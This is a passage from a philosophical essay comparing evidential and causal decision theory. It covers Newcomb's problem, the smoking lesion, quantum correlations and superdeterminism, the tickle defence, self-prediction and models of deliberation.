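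Such a discovery would not create a Newcomb problem. Under both EDT and CDT, a chooser at A who wanted B to show "yes" would use setting 1, because her setting affects the reading. Equilibrium hides a causal influence that she cannot exploit, whereas on the usual view a chooser does not influence the contents of Newcomb's box at all.

*Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations* quotes John Bell, who found no-signalling unsatisfactory as a principle of basic physics because it mentions human abilities. He asked, "Who do we think we are?" and wondered whether the signallers included chemists, plants or pocket calculators. This is less of a problem for decision theory, which is already about what an agent can know and do.

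### Hidden variables correlated with the settings

In other theories, no influence travels faster than light, and the particles' hidden variables are instead correlated with the settings people will choose, as in the hypothesis of anticipating lists. Bédard (2026), in *Another Triumph of Locality*, rejects such explanations and argues that quantum theory can account for the results locally if it also applies to observers.

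The assumption that such lists break is statistical independence. If λ stands for the hidden variables and a and b for the two settings, it requires that

P(λ | a & b) = P(λ)

Waegell and McQueen (2025), in *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories*, interpret statistical independence as a claim about samples. If half the apples in a large crop are red and someone fills a box at random, about half the apples in the box should be red. Where statistical independence fails, particles measured at one setting are not a fair sample of all the particles, however carefully the experimenters randomise.

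Cafiero, Molinari and Hance (2026), in *The Burden of Fundamentality*, argue that a theory can break statistical independence without being superdeterministic. In a superdeterministic model, the hidden variables determine or constrain the settings. In a backward-in-time model, the settings constrain the hidden variables, even though the variables come first. They express the difference by asking what a model treats as an input. Backward-in-time models take the settings as free inputs and let λ depend on them. Superdeterministic models give the settings probabilities of their own and deny that

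P(a & b | λ) = P(a & b)

By the ordinary rules of probability, this equation fails whenever the earlier one does, so we cannot distinguish the two types of model by frequencies alone, and EDT gives the same advice for both. But if the chooser's setting does not affect the particles, CDT may require her to bet against the quantum statistics in the two-receiver bets.

Waegell and McQueen classify the models differently. They call any theory in which random sampling systematically fails superdeterministic, but argue that backward-in-time models need not be. In one such model, Alice measures one entangled particle and Bob the other. The influence runs from the source to Alice's measurement, back in time to the source, and then to Bob. His particle therefore gets its state after her measurement in causal order, though before it in time. When she chooses her setting, the state of his particle is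 not yet part of what she is sampling, so her sample can be fair. Cafiero and colleagues reject this criterion because it would also exclude Invariant Set Theory, which they regard as the most developed theory of one superdeterministic type.

### What would happen to someone who read the variables first

We can apply the chief's test to these models by imagining an experimenter who reads λ and then tries to choose a setting that does not suit it. In models where influence runs backward in time, she normally cannot read λ before choosing. Cafiero and colleagues note that such models typically do not let anyone use this influence to send a signal into the past.

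In one of the stories Waegell and McQueen use to illustrate some superdeterministic models, goblins inspect the particles and then tamper with the experimenter's brain, so that she chooses only settings at which the particles will give the results quantum mechanics predicts. If she read the particles' hidden variables and tried to use another setting, she would be unable to, like the chief whose limbs will not move.

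In a different story, the goblins first examine whatever will determine her choice and then prepare the particles to match. They resemble Newcomb's predictor, and the correlation is reliable only if she cannot read the particles before she chooses, or if the goblins can also foresee how she will react to what she reads. No influence travels backwards in time, and CDT treats the particles as it treats the closed box.

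### Conspiracy and free choice

Bell thought that superdeterminism would make the apparent free will of experimenters an illusion. Waegell and McQueen disagree with a common reply, from Augustin Baas and Baptiste Le Bihan, that it threatens freedom no more than ordinary determinism does. Suppose an experimenter measures a batch of photons with one arrangement of her polarisers. In an ordinary deterministic world, she could have measured the same batch with another arrangement if she had wanted to. In some superdeterministic models, that batch cannot be measured with the other arrangement, so she would have failed even if she had wanted to do it. Philosophers who think freedom requires the ability to do otherwise should say that she is less free, but those who follow Frankfurt and require only that she acts on desires she endorses don't have to accept that conclusion.

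Physicists often use "free choice" in a stronger sense, which *Contingent Free Choice* calls independent free choice. First, the choice must be uncorrelated with everything outside its future, meaning everything that a light signal sent at that moment could not reach. Second, none of those things would have been different if the choice had been different. If all choices were free in this sense, taking one box would be no evidence about the money, so Newcomb's problem could not arise. Someone who accepts the predictor's record and takes both boxes has already given up the first condition and relies only on the second, so she cannot defend the second by appealing to the physicists' definition as a whole.

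Giacomo Andreoletti and Louis Vervoort trace the charge that superdeterminism is a conspiracy theory to the counterfactual that if the experimenter had chosen another arrangement, she would have had a different batch of photons. They think this looks less suspicious if we assume that no influence travels faster than light. Waegell and McQueen answer that the real trouble is deception, because everything experimenters have seen leads them to believe that they could use either arrangement on the same batch, and in these theories that belief is always wrong.

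Tim Maudlin compares superdeterminists to someone defending the tobacco industry against trials in which researchers expose randomly chosen animals to smoke. The defender insists that the random procedure somehow picked the animals that were going to get cancer anyway. The comparison matters for decision theory because people use random assignment to distinguish a harmful habit from one that merely shares a cause with a disease, as in the smoking lesion problem. If hidden variables could bias any random procedure, no trial could make that distinction.

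Superdeterminists therefore confine the bias to quantum experiments. Waegell and McQueen agree that this is consistent, since the same coin tosses could divide patients fairly between treatments and still select unfair samples of entangled particles. But they want an explanation for the exception, and they call the programme "pre-scientific" until someone provides one. Andreoletti and Vervoort locate λ in an ultimate theory of everything, and say their defence would hold even if physicists could never construct that theory. Cafiero and colleagues object that assuming the theory is fundamental to protect it from criticism is metaphysics, not science. The objection is reasonable, since one could protect almost any correlation from refutation by attributing it to variables in a theory that nobody has.

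### Hidden by cardboard or hidden by law

Some hidden facts are much harder for the chooser to observe than others. A cardboard lid hides Newcomb's million. In the "Click!" example that Price and Liu discuss, the man could open the envelope before he speaks. Dummett said that if the man then says "Click!", it follows that he would not have found a bill if he had looked first. Anyone who found a bill and then said "Click!" would refute the rule that the envelope has no bill in it when the man says "Click!".

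The tiny cheque in Schmidt's story is harder to see, but the dwarfs tell people only that it will take them a long time to build instruments that can detect it. In the de Broglie–Bohm theory, the exact positions of particles cannot be known as long as the particles stay in quantum equilibrium, but the theory's laws of motion alone do not guarantee that they will. Superdeterminists may have in mind variables that no one will ever measure.

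The reason the factor is hidden doesn't directly matter to a chooser who must decide now and cannot look. EDT and CDT use her credences, which can be the same whether a lid or a law of nature hides the factor. But it does matter whether she can get the information before she acts. If she can, looking is one more option to evaluate, and an evidentialist may refuse even a free look because of what she would do afterwards.

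The reason for her ignorance does affect how far she should trust the correlation, because statistics about people who never looked may not apply to people who can. The dwarfs' forecasts, for example, depend on the long delay before events on their scale affect people, and a detector that displayed the cheque immediately would remove that delay. The dwarfs would then have to forecast how the player would respond to the display, and if she was determined to take the £1,000 on seeing £1,000,000 and to leave it on seeing £0, no forecast would be correct. Nobody can break the correlation this way if a physical law rules out detectors, but if only a lid hides the cheque, anyone who opens it could.

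The distinction is more awkward for Price, who counts a correlation as causal when the chooser could not have discovered the fact before choosing. If "could" means only what people can do today, the invention of a better microscope would stop the player's choice from affecting the cheque, even in a round where nobody used it. If it also includes whatever future instruments might reveal, her choice never affected the cheque.

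### The adviser who can see inside

In 1974, George Schlesinger used an imagined observer to argue for taking both boxes, and Schmidt's player puts the argument to the dwarfs. Someone who wished her well and could see into the second box would tell her to take both, whether he saw £1,000,000 or £0. She knows this without meeting him, so she asks why she shouldn't follow his advice.

The dwarfs reply that no such adviser exists, since even their messages take too long to reach her. If she asks before they make their prediction, they advise her to leave the £1,000, because they will foresee this and write the larger cheque. Once they have made it, advice is useless because, from their point of view, her decision is already inevitable.

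This explains why nobody can use the adviser to break the correlation, but it does not answer Schlesinger's argument, which does not require the player to receive a message. The adviser would give the same advice whatever the amount on the cheque, so the player can work out the advice in advance. The delay only prevents her from learning the amount.

An evidentialist can better reply that the adviser would say "take both" in either case, so hearing him say it would tell the player nothing about the cheque. Leaving the £1,000 would still be excellent evidence of £1,000,000. If he told her the cheque's amount instead, EDT would also recommend taking everything, but she would then face a different problem. Ahmed made the same point about Pollock's genetic test.

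The adviser's position is also odd if the predictor never errs. When he sees the £1,000,000, he knows the player will leave the £1,000, so he is recommending something he knows she will not do. If he could see the whole state of the world in 10 million BC, he could work out from the laws which way Suzie will move her hand, and his advice to move it the other way would contradict the laws and the past. The adviser does not have this difficulty with Neal's statistical predictor, who is right 77% of the time. People often take both boxes when the million is there, and his advice is worth $1,000 to anyone who follows it.

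In the bets on two receivers, the chooser cannot use Schlesinger's argument to decide how to bet, even if the particles carry lists correlated with the settings she will choose. An adviser who saw the list YYN would tell her to use settings 1 and 2 and bet on a match, while for YNY he would recommend settings 1 and 3. His advice depends on the list, which she cannot see, so she cannot work it out for herself. If he could advise her in every run, she would always win $2, and the readings at different settings would match every time instead of in a quarter of the runs.

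## What the chooser must not know about her own motives and choice

A chooser can learn about a hidden factor without observing it. If the factor influences her choice by giving her a desire, she may notice the desire before she acts, and she may then learn nothing more about the factor from her act. Some evidentialists have used this idea to argue that EDT, properly applied, agrees with CDT about the smoking lesion and even about Newcomb's boxes.

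### The tickle defence

*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) retells the thought experiment that gives the argument its name. Suppose a person feels a tickle in her little finger if and only if the predictor has put the million in the box. Once she has checked for the tickle, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box. EDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

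Nobody gets such a tickle, but the philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a rational person always has a substitute, her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. Philosophers call this a metatickle. Eells reasoned that a common cause can influence a rational person's act only by influencing what she believes and wants. Let T be a full description of her beliefs and desires, A an act and C the common cause. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, writes his condition as

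P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C)

Given T, the common cause makes no difference to how likely the act is. By the ordinary rules of probability, the act is then no evidence about the common cause either. If the act and a state S are correlated only through C, it follows that

P(S | A & T) = P(S | T)

The right-hand side is the weight that CDT gives to S when the chooser knows T, so the two theories agree. The last step assumes that the common cause screens off its effects from each other. Eells and Sober later defended EDT without that assumption in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*.

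Another invented population of 1,000 people shows how the correlation disappears. Half have the lesion. Of these carriers, 60% get cancer, compared with 10% of non-carriers. The lesion affects smoking only by producing a craving, which 400 of the 500 carriers and 100 of the 500 non-carriers have. Whether or not they have the lesion, 90% of people with the craving smoke, compared with 10% of people without the craving.

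| | Smokers | Of whom get cancer | Non-smokers | Of whom get cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have the craving | 450 | 225 (50%) | 50 | 25 (50%) |
| Do not have it | 50 | 10 (20%) | 450 | 90 (20%) |
| Everyone | 500 | 235 (47%) | 500 | 115 (23%) |

As before, smoking is worth 1 and cancer −100. An evidentialist who knows only the bottom row values smoking at 1 − 47 = −46 and abstaining at −23, so she abstains. If she knows that she has the craving, she values smoking at 1 − 50 = −49 and abstaining at −50, so she smokes.

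The defence is also meant to cover Newcomb's boxes, because a metatickle doesn't have to be a craving. Eells assumed that the predictor had found something in the chooser's way of thinking that also showed up in her beliefs and desires. If she knows those beliefs and desires, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. This answers the charge that EDT gives bad advice, but it doesn't help an evidentialist like Ahmed, who thinks that taking one box is right.

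### When knowing one's motives is not enough

According to *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988), the defence assumes that a rational person's choices depend only on her beliefs, desires and deliberation. It also assumes that she knows this and is sufficiently aware of all three.

Lewis accepted that a fully rational person with complete self-knowledge could never face a Newcomb problem, but thought decision theory should also advise everyone else. People are sometimes moved by things other than their beliefs and desires, and they cannot always tell how strong their desires are. Suppose people in the example misread their craving one time in five, whether or not they smoke or have the lesion. Among those who believe they have the craving, 182 of 370 smokers get cancer (49%), compared with 38 of 130 non-smokers (29%). Smoking is again evidence of cancer, because it suggests that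 the person has read her craving correctly. EDT now values smoking at about −48 and abstaining at −29, so it recommends abstaining. CDT uses the group's overall risk, 44%, for both acts and recommends smoking.

Huttegger replies to Lewis that real people may also fail to meet CDT's demands, such as working out every relevant causal relationship. He wants to compare the best versions of the two theories, and leaves open how well people could follow them. That is a fair way to compare idealized theories, but it does not help a smoker who is unsure of her own motives and wants advice.

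The defence also fails if the hidden factor affects the chooser's deliberation. In Neal's version of the lesion, it doesn't affect desires but makes people more likely to reason as CDT recommends, so a chooser's desires give her no evidence about whether she has it. Eells set such cases aside by supposing that the chooser considers any influence of the common cause on her reasoning too weak to matter. She could instead include her decision rule among the things she knows about herself, which would screen off Neal's lesion. But a factor might influence which argument occurs to her next, or whether she makes a mistake in a calculation, and she cannot know these things until she has finished thinking.

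No amount of self-knowledge short of certainty about her act would remove the correlation between Suzie's movement and P. Whatever T contains, P is certain to be true if she lowers her hand and false if she raises it. Even if the ancient state of the world influenced her only through her desires, as Eells assumed, it also determined everything else that affects her movement, including every neuron, so knowing her desires does not make her movement irrelevant to P. As long as she thinks that either movement is possible, the correlation remains, and EDT and CDT continue to recommend different bets.

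A predictor who measures particles can have the same advantage over her. Suppose one of Schmidt's players knows her motives well enough to be 90% sure she will leave the £1,000. Leaving it still raises her confidence in the large cheque from 90% to 100%, and taking it lowers it to zero, because the dwarfs have also calculated whatever will settle her decision in the last second. If they had forecast her choice only from motives she knows about, the correlation would disappear.

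In the bet on yesterday's ion, EDT's recommendation depends on whether she can feel the ion's influence. Suppose the ion's only effect is an urge to raise her hand, which she notices, and the urge makes her 60% confident that the ion was on the left. Her confidence then stays at 60% whatever she does, so EDT values lowering her hand at $7 and raising it at $6, and agrees with CDT. If she can't feel the ion's influence, the original figures of 60% and 40% still apply, and EDT recommends raising her hand.

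### Whether she can predict her own choice

A chooser who knew all her motives and how she reasons could apparently predict her own choice. If she were certain of it, she would give every other act probability zero. Probabilities conditional on those acts would then be undefined, so EDT could not evaluate them.

Even an uncertain prediction of one's own choice can seem wrong. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a man who expects to gamble away a windfall, although he agrees there are better uses for it. He says he is only predicting what anyone who knows him would predict. He seems to be treating a decision he has to make as a fact to guess.

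In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) argues that a person should not assign probabilities to the options she is deciding between. Suppose she prefers act a to act b, and someone offers her a bet that pays $10 if she does a. Since she controls whether she does a, she would pay any price below $10, do a and keep the difference. If the price she is willing to pay measures her confidence, she must be certain that she will do a. But then b is no longer a real possibility for her, so a theory of choice has no options left to rule out.

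The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz objected that her willingness to buy the bet and do a does not show how confident she is that she will do a. Levi accepts that she could have probabilities for her own choices without contradicting herself, but he denies that she could use them to calculate how good her options are. He and Wolfgang Spohn both conclude that these probabilities would have no useful role in deliberation.

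For Newcomb's problem, Levi draws a drastic conclusion. He takes the predictor's record to show how often people take one box when he has predicted it. EDT needs the reverse probability:

P(predicted one | takes one) = P(takes one | predicted one) × P(predicted one) / P(takes one)

This calculation uses the probability that she takes one box, which Levi says she cannot have while deliberating. He concludes that the case is not a proper decision problem and creates no conflict between EDT and CDT.

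The conclusion does not follow if she learns how accurate the predictor is for people who take one box and for people who take both, as most versions now stipulate. This gives her the probabilities that EDT needs directly. Frank Ramsey thought that a person can have a degree of belief in q given p without having one in p. Levi accepts theories that evaluate an option by the probabilities of its consequences given that option. His argument counts against Jeffrey's version of EDT, which assigns probabilities to acts, but a version that does not assign them can still recommend taking one box.

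This may be a bigger problem for CDT. Its advice about some bets on entangled particles depended on how confident the chooser was that she would use settings 1 and 2. If she cannot have that confidence, she needs another basis for her credences about the particles' lists.

### Joyce's reply

Joyce thinks that deliberation requires a person to have beliefs about her own decisions. These beliefs are unusual because they are self-fulfilling. If she becomes sure that she will decide on A, her confidence helps bring about that decision and so provides its own evidence. As A starts to look better than the alternatives, she becomes more confident that she will choose it. Joyce agrees with Levi that this confidence should not affect how good A is, and he rejects any argument of the form "I will probably do A, so I should".

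He also holds that a free agent may ignore earlier evidence about what she is likely to do. Jeffrey argued late in his career that someone bound by the correlations in Newcomb's problem could not regard herself as choosing freely, so the problem was not a real decision and did not count against EDT. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, replies that the chooser can create evidence about her act that outweighs the earlier correlations. He concludes that she is making a real decision and that Newcomb problems are therefore counterexamples to EDT.

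Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think that Levi and Joyce disagree mostly about words. Joyce counts a developing intention as a kind of belief, while Levi reserves "prediction" for beliefs based on ordinary evidence. They agree that a person who is deciding does not find out what she will do by looking at her past behavior. Liu and Price compare this to being asked whether you believe that it is raining, which you answer by looking at the weather rather than at your own mind. In the same way, someone who is still deciding answers "What will I do?" by answering "What should I do?"

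Liu and Price admit that one could easily build a decision-maker that has ordinary evidence about its own choice while it deliberates. An example is a person with a digital assistant that forecasts her choices from her purchases and restaurant bookings, if we count the two of them as a single agent. They have some sympathy with the view that such a combination would not be an agent in the proper sense.

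Even if a chooser is free to ignore her record, her act may still be evidence about the past. Ramsey thought an act is never such evidence for the person performing it, though it may be for other people. If he was right, taking one box gives the chooser no evidence that the million is there, and EDT recommends taking both. His view is hard to apply to Suzie, who can disregard everything she knows about her habits and still be certain that P is true if she lowers her hand. Price allows for such cases by treating the correlation as causal.

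If people can predict their own choices, some strange situations also become possible. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) imagines Bob, who is very good at predicting his own actions and inclined to do the opposite of whatever he predicts. He can't stay accurate for long if he acts on that inclination. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, describes a predictor who knows how likely the chooser thinks she is to take each of ten boxes. He puts the prize in the first box to which she gives a probability of 10% or less. At least one box must meet that condition, and she can work out which one has the prize, yet she is at least 90% sure that she will take a different box. Hoang concludes that no method of deciding can guarantee choices that the chooser expects to be best. Levi could take the example as another reason not to assign probabilities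 to one's options.

### Huttegger's model of deliberation

Eells assumed that a person knows her metatickle but did not explain how she comes to know it. Brian Skyrms tried to model how she does. In his model, a chooser starts with some probability of taking both boxes and becomes more inclined towards whichever choice EDT currently favours. She learns more about herself from this change, which alters the probabilities that EDT uses.

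Let the gap be the probability of the million if she takes one box, minus its probability if she takes both. With the usual prizes, EDT favours taking one box as long as the gap is above 0.001. Skyrms assumed that the gap shrinks to zero as she becomes certain of either choice, because by then she knows her own mind. Suppose the gap is 3.2x(1 − x), where x is her probability of taking both boxes. At x = 0.5 the gap is 0.8, so she moves towards taking one box. She stops when x reaches about 0.0003, where the gap has fallen to 0.001 and the two choices look equally good. If she moved any closer to certainty, taking both would look better and she would turn back. She remains 99.97% sure that she will take one box but never fully decides. Only someone who began almost certain of taking both boxes would end up taking them, so EDT does not come to agree with CDT as Eells promised it would.

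Eells responded by adding a sense of urgency that pushes people out of indecision. Huttegger objects that impatience is not part of EDT, so adding it amounts to a new theory. He instead drops the assumption that the gap closes only as the chooser becomes certain what she will do. In his model, continued reflection on her attitudes closes the gap even while she is undecided, and it does not reopen.

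Suppose the gap starts at 0.8 and halves with each round of reflection. EDT favours one box for the first nine rounds. After the tenth, the gap is about 0.0008, taking both boxes is worth roughly $219 more, and her inclination starts to reverse. If she carries on, she becomes certain that she will take both. She would not stop at a tie between the options, since on Huttegger's view a careful person has no reason to stop thinking while her act and the prediction are still correlated.

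The model shows that EDT and CDT can agree, but it assumes that reflection will uncover whatever the chooser's act would otherwise have revealed. Huttegger admits that reflection may not do so. A chooser might believe that the predictor knows things about how she makes decisions that she could never discover by thinking. She would then lack what he calls integrity, since she would not believe that her choice depended only on her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she accepts. He considers this uncomfortable for a follower of either theory. A causal decision theorist in this position would take both boxes, but she too would believe that something other than her reasons was influencing her.

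Huttegger treats a lack of integrity as a special failure, but it is harder to call it one in the cases from physics. A player who knows about the dwarfs may deliberate as well as anyone can and still believe that the exact arrangement of her particles will settle any remaining doubt. Her gap also stays at 1 however much she reflects, so deliberating under EDT leads her to leave the money. Suzie's deliberation similarly leads to Bet 2.

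Closing the gap does not always produce agreement on an act, either. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better whatever probability the chooser ends up giving to the million. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* points out that Eells's conclusion depends on this kind of dominance. Khan tests Huttegger's model on a version of Death's appointment book in which survival is worth 10 and fleeing to Aleppo costs 1. Once the correlation has gone, the woman should stay in Damascus if she puts the probability that Death is there below 55%, and flee if she puts it above. The outcome of her deliberation can therefore depend on how her probabilities changed while the correlation faded. A causal decision theorist who deliberates in Joyce's way settles on fleeing with a probability slightly below one half, and Khan finds that Huttegger's model cannot reach that result without further, questionable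 assumptions.

### How much more the predictor knows

Hoang measures the predictor's advantage directly. The predictor has all the player's information and perhaps more, and both reason from the same starting probabilities. He works out the probability ω that she will take one box, then uses a biased coin to put the million in with probability ω. She does not know ω. Let p be her own probability that she will take one box, which is also the average value she expects ω to have, and let σ² be the variance of ω, a measure of how far she expects it to differ from p. Hoang shows that

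P(full | one box) = p + σ²/p

P(full | both boxes) = p − σ²/(1 − p)

The difference between them is σ²/(p(1 − p)). If r is the small prize and R the large one, taking one box has at least as high an expected value when

r/R ≤ σ²/(p(1 − p))

Hoang calls these comparisons counterfactual, but they use probabilities conditional on the act, so in the terms used here the result is about EDT. CDT recommends taking both boxes in every case, because the choice does not affect ω or the coin.

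Suppose that the player thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, and that the predictor's only extra information is the position of one ion in her brain. The ion is equally likely to be where it makes ω 60% or where it makes ω 40%. Then σ² is 0.01 and the right-hand side is 0.04, well above the prize ratio of 0.001. The box is 52% likely to be full if she takes one box and 48% likely if she takes both, so under EDT the choices are worth $520,000 and $481,000. If the ion changes ω only to 51% or 49%, the right-hand side is 0.0004. Taking one box is then worth $500,200 and taking both $500,800, so taking both is better under EDT, as it is under CDT. Taking one box is better under EDT only if the ion moves ω more than about 1.6 percentage points from 50%.

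If the predictor knows nothing she does not, σ² is zero and EDT recommends both boxes. If his extra information makes him almost certain what she will do while she remains unsure, the right-hand side approaches 1 and EDT recommends one box whenever the large prize is clearly bigger than the small one. His overall accuracy can therefore be misleading. If she is 99% sure of her own choice, and he has the same information and names the likelier choice, she should expect him to be right about 99% of the time, but this gives her no reason to take one box.

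Hoang's formula requires the predictor to have all of the player's information. In reality, each would know things the other did not, and he leaves that case unsolved. But he notes that one-boxing can still be better if the prediction remains strongly correlated with the player's choice given everything she knows.

### The correlation that has to remain

Let K be the chooser's total evidence when she chooses, including her motives, the course of her deliberation and any beliefs she has about what she will do. In Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes, EDT and CDT conflict only if

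P(full | one box & K) − P(full | both boxes & K) > 0.001

In other problems the threshold depends on the prizes, but some correlation between the act and the hidden factor must always remain given K. Statistics about other people are not enough to show this, because something she knows about herself may screen off the correlation in her own case. Neal places a stricter condition on her knowledge.

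A chooser may therefore face a Newcomb problem when she starts deliberating but not when she finishes. Someone facing a personality tester may come to understand the trait he measured, and once she knows it as well as he does, she should take the extra money according to both theories. This cannot happen to the dwarfs' player. Even if she becomes 99.99% sure that she will take the £1,000, leaving it would still be conclusive evidence of the large cheque.
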